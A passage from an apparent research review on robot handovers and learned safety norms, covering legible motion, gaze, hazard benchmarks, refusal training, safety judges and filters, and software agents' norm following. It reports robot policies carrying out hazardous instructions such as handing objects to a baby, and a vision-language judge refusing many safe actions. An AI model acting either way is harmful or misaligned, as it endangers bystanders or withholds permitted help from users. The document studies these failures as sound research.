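| 20 cm | 64% | 84% |
| 30 cm | 75% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 86% | 92% |
| 50 cm | 94% | 96% |

An observer learns little about the gripper's goal when it moves forward, because it gets closer to both hands, but learns more when it moves right, because it gets closer to one hand and further from the other. With checks every 10 centimetres, weighted by the time remaining, the straight path has a legibility of 0.63 and the detour 0.72. An observer who wants to be 80% sure of the goal before reaching has to wait until the gripper has come 35 centimetres forward on the straight path, compared with 17 on the detour. The detour is only 5 centimetres longer than the straight path, which is 63 centimetres.

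A robot that maximised this score without limit would swing further and further out. Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven degrees of exaggeration on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals. Some exaggeration helped people identify the goal sooner, but beyond a certain point, adding more didn't help further. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, the most exaggerated path left them less confident than a moderate one did, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

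The formula also doesn't account for danger. When the researchers added an obstacle, the legible path passed closer to it than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. A wide swing with a knife in the gripper could take the blade past a third person. If the intended receiver is standing between two other people, the straight path is already the most legible, so the robot needs some other signal.

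### What efficient demonstrations teach

If demonstrators take the shortest path to each receiver, a cloned policy learns to do the same. More of these demonstrations make the robot more predictable, but they don't teach it to swing away from a person who isn't the intended receiver. That swing appears in the data only if demonstrators made it, and people have most reason to make it when someone is trying to read their movements.

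Even if a robot copies a person's movement faithfully, it may not look the same to an observer, because people expect different things of a robot's body than of a human's. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people slowed-down videos of a dot, the robot HERB or a person moving toward one of two objects, by either a direct or an exaggerated path. People identified the goal sooner and more reliably from the exaggerated path. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, they scored 6.75 for the exaggerated path and 5.73 for the direct one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

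People expected the dot and the person to take the direct path, but for HERB, the exaggerated path matched their expectations at least as well. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above. A robot that copied a person's direct reach could therefore be both hard to read and unexpected.

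Exaggeration helped less in the videos of a person. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest this is because people have firm expectations of human movement, so even a slight oddity makes them less sure of the goal. If so, human demonstrators will tend to exaggerate less than would be useful for a robot.

### When carrying looks like offering

An observer also needs to know whether the robot is offering the object at all. *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs* (Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2011) reports how often this went wrong when the robot HERB served drinks at a public event. HERB picked up a bottle, turned towards the visitors with its arm already in the offering position, and said "Please take the drink". Visitors took 29 drinks. In 15 cases they tried too early, in seven they needed prompting from staff, and only seven handovers went smoothly. In another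 28 attempts nobody took the bottle, and the robot dropped it in a bin.

The researchers proposed two remedies. Spatial contrast means offering the object in a pose that people would not confuse with another action, such as carrying or showing it. Temporal contrast means changing clearly from the carrying pose to the offering pose, so that the change signals when the robot is offering the object. To find a distinctive offering pose, the researchers showed 50 people 15 pictures of the robot holding a drink. Most people recognised an offer in only four of the pictures, and the arm was extended in all four.

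In the experiment that Strabala and colleagues drew on for their handover procedure, HERB brought drinks to 24 people with or without each kind of contrast. Half of the participants watched the robot, while the others did a computer task. When the robot drove up with its arm already extended, nine people tried to take the bottle too early, and some held on to it while the robot was still moving. Three people tried to take it too early when the carrying and handover poses were less distinctive but still similar to each other. Nobody did when the robot carried the bottle close to its body and then reached out.

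Temporal contrast significantly reduced the time people spent waiting with a hand on the bottle, but spatial contrast did not significantly reduce the time the robot spent waiting for them. Cakmak and colleagues note that participants knew the robot would only be delivering drinks, so they had no other intention to confuse with an offer. The nine early attempts suggest that people did recognize the extended arm as an offer, but too soon, and if the robot had been holding a knife instead of a bottle, they would have been grabbing at a moving blade.

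Recordings of people show the difference between carrying an object and offering it, but not always in a form that a robot can use. The givers in Strabala and colleagues' kitchen study often carried an object in both hands and freed one hand to offer it, which a one-armed robot cannot copy. A teleoperator in a hurry may leave the robot's arm extended between handovers because pulling it back takes time. A written rule about the carrying posture avoids both problems.

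### Where the robot looks and when it pauses

The best evidence that copying people can help comes from research on gaze. For *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) filmed 12 people passing bottles to each other 120 times. In 68% of the handovers, the giver looked at where the exchange would happen. In another 13%, the giver looked there and then up at the receiver's face. The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a robot with two arms and a movable head, and compared them with keeping its head pointed at the floor.

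They analysed the first handover for each of 96 people, since people reached sooner the second time whatever the robot did. The robot's movement took two seconds:

| Robot's gaze | Average time at which people reached |
|---|---|
| At the floor | 2.54 s |
| At the place of exchange, then at the person's face | 2.26 s |
| At the place of exchange | 1.91 s |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. When the robot looked at the place of exchange, people typically reached before its arm had stopped. They tended to prefer the version that also looked at their face, but this could be due to chance. Zheng, Moon and colleagues went through videos of 97 people frame by frame and found that the robot's gaze also changed where they looked (*Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*, 2014).

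Reaching for an object earlier is not always safer. Moon and colleagues warn that someone who takes hold before the robot is ready to let go may pull hard and damage or drop the object. A robot that copies people's gaze but releases as slowly as ergoCub would make this more likely.

A cloned policy would not learn this gaze from most robot data. Recordings of a teleoperated arm contain the operator's commands but not where the operator was looking, and many robot arms have no head to turn. Researchers can measure gaze, as *Anticipatory Gaze Dynamics in Human-to-Human Object Handover* did with motion capture and eye tracking in more than 3,600 trials. Without such measurements, somebody has to notice the pattern and program it, as Moon's team did.

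Smooth handovers lack some useful signals. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues had the robot HERB hand coloured blocks to 32 people, who sorted them into a yellow and a blue box. As each person took a block, HERB turned its head towards one box to suggest where to put it. For half of the participants, it let go of the more ambiguous blocks at once. For the others, it held on for an extra second, until its head was facing the box.

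In the test, the robot suggested putting a block that was 70% one colour in the box of the other colour. With the delay, 63% of people followed the suggestion, compared with 19% without it. People also looked at the robot's head for twice as long with the delay. The delay seems to have done more than attract attention, because even among people who noticed the suggestion, 83% followed it with the delay and 33% without. Admoni and colleagues think people may have assumed that the robot meant something by the delay.

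A policy trained on ordinary handovers would learn to avoid such a pause. That may be better when the object is a knife, since a few participants in the block study responded to the delay by focusing on pulling the block free.

### Four reaches that felt the same

If human-like movement were enough to make a robot readable, people should notice when a robot reaches the way people do. In *An Experimental Validation and Comparison of Reaching Motion Models for Unconstrained Handovers* (2021), Chan, Tran and colleagues found that parts of ellipses and hyperbolas matched the curves of people's reaches better than the minimum-jerk paths that roboticists had long used. In *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022), Calvert, Tran and colleagues then tested whether people taking objects from a robot could tell the difference.

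A robot arm handed a water bottle, a vitamin bottle and a cube to 32 people along each of four paths. One path was an ellipse fitted to human handovers. The other three were minimum-jerk paths: one straight, one curved, and one curved and tilted into the ellipse's plane. After each set of handovers, each person answered ten questions about fluency, trust, safety, predictability and naturalness on a seven-point scale.

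None of the answers differed significantly between the paths. Average ratings for feeling safe ranged from 6.44 to 6.59, and for human-like motion from 4.44 to 4.59. Many participants said they couldn't see any difference.

The result is good evidence that the exact curve of a slow reach matters little when there is one receiver and the meeting point hardly changes. It doesn't show that legibility is unimportant, because people in the experiment had almost nothing to infer. There was only one possible goal, so every path gets a perfect score under the legibility formula. The meeting point varied by no more than 3 centimetres in each direction, and people had three practice handovers to learn where it was.

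The robot was also too slow for the shape of its path to help anyone reach early. Its arm moved for four seconds, while people need about 1.2 seconds for a handover. On average, receivers waited until the arm had stopped, starting to reach 4.15 to 4.28 seconds after the robot did. Judging by the spread of these times, the study could easily have missed a 0.2-second difference between two paths, but probably not a difference as large as the 0.63 seconds between the PR2's best and worst gaze.

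All four paths were smooth and modelled on human movement, so the study did not compare human-like motion with anything clearly unlike it. Higher safety ratings would not have proved that a path was safer either, since people's ratings in R2HandoverSim did not match how often the robot touched the hand in simulation. Calvert and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with different arm speeds, meeting points and receiver positions. Adding a second possible receiver would be even more useful.

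### Legible movement in learned policies

Recent work confirms that a policy is about as legible as its data unless engineers intervene. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 200 software-generated demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks, along paths that ranged from nearly straight to strongly curved. They then froze the policy and added a small network, which they trained on the 20% of demonstrations that scored highest for legibility. They also tested Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that steers the movement away from the wrong goal.

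The results for scenes in which the blocks were easy to confuse were as follows, on scales where the demonstrations run from 0 to 1:

| | Distance kept from the wrong block | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (average) | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary policy | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Policy with the added network | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The ordinary policy roughly reproduced the average of its data, even though the data included clearer paths. The added network made the policy more legible, but Jacquet Crétides and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to exceed the most legible demonstrations. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), which tests a policy with adjustable expressiveness, also treats the most legible demonstrations as an upper bound.

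When the goal was obvious, the 2026 system switched to a second network trained on the most efficient demonstrations, while Legibility Diffuser kept making detours. The system decides when to switch by checking whether the wrong block lies inside an ellipse drawn around the robot's route. Engineers therefore specified what counts as legible and when legibility matters, and the demonstrations supplied only the movements. The evaluation used a distance score and no human observers, and the 2025 work describes this kind of score as less sensitive to subtle differences.

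Inferring the reason for a swing would be more flexible than copying its shape. A robot that inferred that the swing shows which of two receivers it is reaching for could go straight when only one person was there, and work out how far to swing its own arm. To do this, it would need a model of what observers expect, and HERB's observers expected five different things. Language models may have learned the general principle, since animators have written about exaggeration as a standard technique. But the principle doesn't specify how many centimetres the robot can swing before people think it is heading somewhere else.

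### Demonstrating with and without an observer

Researchers could test whether ordinary demonstrations contain such signals by training the same policy on each of two sets. In both, operators would use a robot arm to place a tool on one of two stands 40 centimetres apart. The operators would be alone when recording the first set. For the second, an observer would sit opposite and say which stand the operator was aiming for as soon as the observer was sure.

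There is some reason to expect a difference. Ortenzi and colleagues cite research showing that people alter their movements to communicate with a partner, and Cakmak and colleagues cite a study in which people moved differently when they placed an object in someone's palm instead of a container. Steering a robot might suppress these adjustments, so a third set could come from tracking people's own hands.

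New viewers would then watch each policy's movement until the gripper had come 20 centimetres forward, and guess the stand. The worked example predicts that they would guess correctly 64% of the time for a straight path and 84% for one that swings out. If so, about 75 viewers per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the observer's presence raised the figure from 64% to only 74%, the study would need about 335 viewers per policy.

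The researchers should also record some demonstrations with an observer who has nothing to guess, because operators may just move more slowly and carefully when someone is there. They should also test each policy with a single stand, where swinging out would help nobody. If the policy swings out anyway, it has copied the shape of the signal without learning when to use it.

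## Can safe demonstrations teach what must never happen?

Safe demonstrations can teach a robot to go around a hazard that the demonstrators went around, but very little about actions that nobody considered while recording. Nobody hands a baby a knife in a recording session or is asked to, so the data contain neither the act nor a refusal. It is also hard to infer the prohibition from the act's absence. Even if people with no rule against a hazard would create it in 1% of handovers, a robot would need about 300 demonstrations without it to infer that a rule exists.

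A VLA may also have learned caution from the text and images it was trained on before any robot data. In 2026, several groups tested whether this earlier training keeps a robot from acting unsafely after it has learned its tasks from safe demonstrations.

### The same movement with a different meaning

A robot that fails to push a fork into a power socket may have recognised the danger, or it may have dropped the fork. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated household scenes to separate refusal from inability. Both scenes in a pair have the same layout and require the same kind of movement, but they differ in one object or target and in the wording of the instruction. For example, the robot has to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a cooktop in the other. If it can do the first but doesn't do the second, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

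The benchmark has 51 hazardous scenarios in seven categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and personal harm. The main experiment used ten pairs of safe and hazardous instructions, covering all seven categories. The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks, 100 per task, with no hazardous instructions. They then ran each pair 300 times, half with the safe instruction and half with the hazardous one.

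They recorded how far the robot got as well as whether it finished. An attempt begins when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. The robot commits when the gripper or the object reaches a position from which harm would normally follow, such as just above the opening of a pet's bowl. Commitment counts even if the robot has dropped the object on the way, because a clumsy robot that tries to do something dangerous isn't showing caution. Averaged over the ten pairs, the results were:

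| Model | Completed the safe task | Completed the hazardous task | Committed to the hazardous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The model that completed the most safe tasks also completed the most hazardous ones. As each model learned to complete more of the safe tasks during training, it also completed more of the hazardous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby, π0 completed 71% of the safe handovers and 67% of the hazardous ones.

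One task looks like an exception. π0 committed to the safe version of a microwave task 35% of the time, but to putting an egg in the microwave only 11% of the time. The difference could reflect caution, but an egg is also awkward to pick up. Swapping one object for another changes the grip a little, so the two versions of a task can't require exactly the same movements.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with π0 on a real arm, using an unlit cigarette, a disconnected power strip and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. On average, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. The simulator is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect.

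The experiment shows that safe demonstrations make a robot more able to do harm without adding any restraint. The researchers call this hazard amplification, although the term suggests that the robot becomes more willing to do harm. The experiment also tests obedience to a hazardous request, whereas most handover conventions concern how to carry out a reasonable one. A robot that refused to give a baby a knife could still pass one to a cook blade first.

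### Why knowledge may not reach the movement

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual VLA as a visual encoder that turns camera images into a form a language model can process, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into movement. Fine-tuning usually relies on behaviour cloning, which trains the model only to match the demonstrated actions.

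One policy could do whatever the instruction asks. Another could do the same unless the result would be dangerous, in which case it would withdraw the arm. On 1,000 safe demonstrations, both policies assign the same probabilities to the same actions, so they have the same loss. Training on these demonstrations therefore doesn't favor the second policy, even if the model's language component could describe the danger perfectly.

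Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may suppress a robot's knowledge of hazards, bypass it or leave it unused. They point out that vision-language models recognise many of the hazards in their scenes. But the models they tested were not the ones inside their robots, so this is only indirect evidence that the robots had the knowledge.

*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs) on about 1,500 videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm, and measured how unusual the changes in the models' internal states were. In the vision and language parts, the changes became more unusual as the harm approached and peaked as it began. The parts that generate actions responded less.

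This is what we would expect if information about danger faded on its way to the arm. However, accidents also involve sudden motion and changes in appearance, and after the researchers controlled for these, only about a third of the difference in the vision and language parts remained. The models also processed recordings rather than controlling the robot, so the study supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

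### Demonstrations of refusal

If the data lack refusals, developers can add them. Chen and colleagues generated refusals with a motion planner, so no teleoperator had to act out anything dangerous. In these demonstrations, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, starts moving towards the objects, then returns to its resting position without carrying out the instruction. They mixed these refusals with an equal number of safe demonstrations.

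In simulation, π0's rate of hazardous completions fell from 33% to 4% and its rate of commitment from 61% to 6%, while its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. The results on the real arm were even better:

| Task on the real arm | Safe version, before | Safe version, after | Hazardous version, before | Hazardous version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 83% | 82% | 0% |
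| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 35% | 41% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that a robot can learn a prohibition if someone demonstrates it. The robot lost little skill. The drops in two of the safe tasks could be due to chance, and the average over all five rose slightly.

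The larger drawback is that someone has to foresee the hazards. The refusals used in training seem to have covered the same hazards as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot would refuse a hazard nobody had thought of. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions look or sound alike, including handing things to a baby. This suggests that the model had partly learned which words and objects go with withdrawing the arm, rather than why the action is dangerous.

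If a robot does nothing dangerous in 100 trials, its true rate of dangerous behavior could still be almost 3%.

### Asking another model first

The other remedy leaves the robot's policy unchanged and adds a vision-language model as a judge. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, then allows or refuses the action. If it refuses, the arm holds still. Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy varied greatly between types of hazard:

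| Hazard | Dangerous actions it caught | Safe actions it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal harm | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemicals | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge accepted throwing valuables in the bin. It also rejected more than a fifth of the safe actions involving people, which would frustrate users of a robot whose main job is handing things to people.

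The judge relied heavily on the wording of the request. It caught 92% of the hazards from the text alone but only 24% from the image alone. The second figure overstates the problem, because without the instruction the judge wasn't told what the robot was about to do. Still, a judge that depends on the wording may miss hazards that appear only in the image, such as a toddler standing next to a cook who says "pass me the knife."

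Timing is another difficulty because each judgement took about three seconds. The system therefore requested one at the start and updated it in the background about every 20 steps, but a child can run into a kitchen between updates.

Holding still is not always safe either. The judge's refusal could include opening the gripper, which would drop whatever the robot was carrying. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tested VLAs that had to abandon a task they had already started. They sometimes carried on, and even when they left the task unfinished, they could do something else unsafe, such as dropping a bottle. *RoboRecover* (2026) found that policies that usually succeed from a normal start may recover poorly after something goes wrong. Refusal demonstrations that begin with an empty gripper and a clear instruction would not prepare a robot to stop halfway through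 handing over a knife.

### Runs that succeed unsafely

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes decision safety (whether an action suits the situation) from action safety (whether it stays within physical limits), and treats conformity to people's norms and expectations as a further kind. HazardArena tests decision safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests action safety by checking whether robots that completed ordinary tasks had broken or hit anything, or tilted what they were carrying.

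The researchers used unchanged tasks from two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks. Software recorded forces and positions while 24 policies carried out the tasks. The researchers then scored the recordings against eight kinds of condition written in signal temporal logic, the language that Kshirsagar and colleagues used for handover rules. Each condition applies only where it makes sense, so the limit on tilting doesn't apply when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

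A condition has to hold at every moment, so its score is its worst moment. For a contact force $F(t)$ with a limit of 200 newtons, the score is

$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(200 - F(t)\big)$$

If the force stays at 50 newtons except for one knock of 230, then $\rho = -30$ and the run is unsafe. An average over the run would hide the knock. To compare newtons with degrees, the researchers divide the size of each violation by a fixed scale $\Delta$ and cap the result at 1:

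$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0, -\rho)}{\Delta}\right)$$

The scale for contact force is 200 newtons, so the knock has a severity of 0.15. If the robot also tilts a cup by 21 degrees, when the limit and the scale are both 15 degrees, that violation has a severity of 0.4. The severity of the run is the higher of the two, 0.4.

Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one condition. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one, depending on the policy. Two of the RoboCasa-365 policies are relevant to the argument from scale. Xiaomi's model, pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 43.1% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1. Yet 50.1% of the Xiaomi model's runs were safe, compared with 52.0% of GigaWorld-Policy-0.1's.

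Skill prevents some accidents. Across 18,000 runs, 58% of failed runs broke a safety condition, compared with 22% of successful ones. But within a given set of tasks, success only weakly predicted safety.

The absolute figures depend on strict limits and on the simulator. Pushing a bystander object 6 millimetres counts as a violation. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run broke a condition under every policy, which points to a problem with the task or the limit. Fan and colleagues also warn that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate. None of the simulated scenes included a person. In their small pilot with a real arm, four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

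To make a policy safer, the researchers then ran the π0.5 policy 1,600 times, picked out 607 pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the model to prefer the safe run in each pair. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell by less than one percentage point. This training requires unsafe examples, which ordinary demonstrations don't include, but developers can generate as many as they want in a simulator without hurting anyone.

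### Demonstrations with hazards in them

Ordinary demonstrations may contain knocks and spills, so a robot trained on them could behave unsafely because of flaws in its data. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this explanation by having people specify a few key positions for each task and a motion planner generate collision-free paths between them. People then screened the results, leaving 19,664 demonstrations of 40 tasks.

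Eight VLAs trained on this data. In the tests, any breach of a safety condition ended the run as a failure. The hardest level contained situations that the training data had left out, such as unfamiliar orientations or obstacles. π0.5 had the highest success rate overall:

| Type of task | Basic | Changed positions or moving obstacles | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object by a safe part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
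| Interact with a simulated person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoid obstacles on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoid a hand holding an object | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

Most failures did not involve a collision. In the hardest version of the last task, π0.5 failed in nearly half of its runs but collided in 10.0%. Cui and colleagues describe robots that hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. When the researchers removed the obstacles from a tabletop scene, π0.5 went straight to its target instead of copying the detours in its training data, so it had apparently learned to respond to obstacles.

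These results favour learning from demonstrations more than HazardArena's do, because the demonstrators here had obstacles in their way. The recordings therefore show both the hazard and the response to it. By contrast, a recording of someone giving a baby a toy doesn't show what to do with a knife.

Collisions fell only slightly with more demonstrations of the same kind. π0.5 collided in 12.7% of runs with 50 demonstrations per task and in 10.0% with 500. Each figure seems to come from about 150 runs, so the difference is about four collisions and could easily be chance. If the difference is real and each further tenfold increase in demonstrations cut collisions by the same proportion, it would take nearly ten more such increases to reach 1%. The motion planner, which was given the exact position of every object, never collided.

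LIBERO-Safety also tests common-sense hazards, but only through questions. Two models designed for robots judged from a still scene whether an instruction was safe, much as in parts of ASIMOV. RoboBrain2.0 rejected 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP rejected 56% and 36%, respectively. These figures measure only whether the models recognized unsafe instructions, because neither model had to move anything.

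### Filters that correct the movement

Huang and colleagues based their safety filter on a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. Let $h$ measure how much room is left between the gripper and an obstacle. The filter requires

$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the room changes and $\alpha$ is a function that grows with $h$. If $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second, the gripper may approach at 20 centimetres per second when 10 centimetres are left, but at only 2 centimetres per second when 1 centimetre is left. In theory it never arrives.

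In their experiments on a real arm, the ordinary demonstrations included an obstacle, but it never blocked the robot's way. When the researchers then put one in the robot's path, the trained policies collided in every run. The demonstrations were safe but had shown the robot nothing about how to avoid obstacles.

With the filter, the same policies never collided, but they completed only 5% or 40% of tasks, depending on the model. Varied demonstrations raised the completion rate but do not replace the filter. Without it, a policy trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. A policy trained on demonstrations of going around obstacles did so in 65% and 35%. These figures are rough because the main tests had only 20 runs for each task, but the filter's advantage is too large to be chance.

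The filter enforces a written rule by calculation, so the result supports the view that engineers should specify what must never happen. But the filter works only with distances, and someone has to specify which objects it must keep apart.

### Turning down a dangerous concept

In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) intervened between the language part and the movement. They first listed concepts that appear in a robot's tasks, such as gasoline, a bowl or a knife. For each concept, a language model wrote sample instructions and assigned a harmfulness weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. They then ran the samples through the VLA to find a direction in its internal state associated with that concept.

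While the robot works, the system describes its current internal state as a mixture of these directions, where the coefficient $z_i$ shows how strongly concept $i$ is present. It then calculates

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i|$$

If $s$ exceeds 0.85, the system reduces the coefficients of up to eight of the riskiest concepts by 60% before the state reaches the action part. Suppose the knife has a weight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.8. It contributes 0.72 to $s$, so the robot carries on. If a child with a weight of 0.3 and a coefficient of 0.6 then comes into view, $s$ rises to 0.90 and the system cuts the knife's coefficient to 0.32.

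In simulation, OpenVLA carried out 84.7% of explicitly hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. The method reduced this to 7.8%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8%. Adding a safety prompt instead reduced the hazardous share only to 41.2% and lowered success on harmless tasks to 67.4%. The results for π0.5 were similar.

This shows that information about hazardous objects reaches the last layer before the movement. But another model supplied the weights, so the VLA's own assessment of danger played no part. The score also adds up objects without accounting for how they relate, so in the example, scissors next to the knife could push the total over the threshold just as the child did. If the robot's internal representation of the knife has weakened, the robot may fail to pick it up without having refused to, which is the ambiguity that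 paired scenes are meant to remove.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on someone anticipating the hazards. Some of the protection still carries over to new settings. When they applied a list of concepts from one benchmark to another, the harmful share fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, compared with 10.9% for a list made for the second benchmark.

### Danger that depends on the room

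In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need safeguards that account for context. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous wherever it comes from, but a robot asked to pour hot water has to check whether a mug or a hand is underneath. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises their three proposals: explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

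The experiments support combining these methods. Refusal demonstrations handled hazards that were easy to tell apart, the judge caught nearly all the electrical and fire hazards, and the filter prevented collisions with obstacles that no demonstrator had met. Combining them helps less when they miss the same hazards, which may happen if developers use similar language models to write the rules, judge the actions and weight the concepts. The judge, for example, overlooked the hazard of valuables in the bin.

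### Keeping some hazards out of the training data

Researchers could find out whether a robot has learned general caution or only a list of specific hazards by demonstrating refusals for half of a set of hazards and testing the robot on the other half. Each test should pair a hazardous scene with a safe one and use the same instruction in both, so that the robot can't tell them apart from the wording. For example, the instruction could be "pass the knife to the person at the table," with a toddler-sized mannequin at the table in one scene and an adult-sized one in the other. The robot should still have to hand the knife to the adult, handle first, because otherwise a policy that refused every knife would get a perfect score.

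A second policy would train on the same number of ordinary safe demonstrations, and a third on safe demonstrations with hazards nearby, such as one where the giver lays the knife on the counter when a child reaches for it. If refusals reduced dangerous handovers from 40% to 20% for the hazards left out of training, about 80 trials per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

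The researchers should also ask each model's language component whether the scene is dangerous, before and after fine-tuning. If its answers remain correct while the arm delivers the knife, the knowledge is still there but isn't affecting the arm's movement. If the answers get worse, fine-tuning has damaged the knowledge itself, and connecting it to the arm would not be enough.

Developers could use such an experiment to compare methods, but not to certify a robot as safe. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous handovers happen less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 trials with no dangerous handovers, and they would have to repeat those trials after every retraining.

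## What the robots' failures show about norm learning in general-purpose agents

People give software agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, files and a command line, the same kind of incomplete instructions they give robots. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space doesn't add that it should keep the only copy of a thesis. These agents fail in four ways similar to robots: they copy habits that aren't norms, miss signals a person would act on, do damage nobody thought to forbid, and break rules they know. But the causes and remedies often differ from those for robots.

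### Copying quirks along with rules

A robot that watched people pass keys to someone who was tidying up would learn to keep hold of the handle, because most givers did what was convenient for them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell such habits from rules that a group enforces. A newcomer agent answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by reading the reasoning of two other agents. They shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed an unstated rule, such as including a particular symbol or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response." The researchers made the 48 rules arbitrary so that the newcomer could not know them from its training.

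A newcomer that only remembered its last ten debates rarely followed the rule. Adding a module that edited its messages to fit the group's rule helped considerably. The researchers then gave the other agents quirks that nobody enforced, and the modules copied those too. The better a model followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. In one case, the rule was to include a single symbol, but the module's learned description also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

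The copying continued even when it hurt performance. Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and introduced long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but less so when copying has a downside for them.

### Failing to look for the deciding fact

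The ergoCub policy without touch data let go too early because it could not detect whether anyone was pulling. A software agent can usually find the information it lacks if it looks for it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models 205 simple requests to carry out on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's wireless earphones. A thoughtful helper would switch the sound to mono so that both people hear everything. It would also notice that the user's volume balance is set far to one side, and resume the podcast, which pauses when the sound changes to mono.

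The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so it often did most of what the user needed. In 156 partly successful runs, the researchers found agents that acted without checking the calendar or current settings, or that turned on a feature without the other settings it depended on. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

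These pass rates show that agents often don't use information available to them. They are weak evidence of how well agents handle everyday requests, though, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, separated failing to notice the relevant facts from not knowing the norm. They gave three models 550 simulated scenes from a first-person view, each with an ordinary goal that the model could reach politely or rudely. For example, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or somewhere else. Without guidance, the models' plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7%. The researchers then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help:

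| Added to the instruction | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects and where they are | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule, while a list of general norms hardly helped. The model therefore seems to have encoded most of the norms but failed to apply them to the scene. The descriptions may exaggerate this effect, because the people who wrote them chose which objects to mention, and that choice is itself a hint.

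### Finishing the task and doing damage

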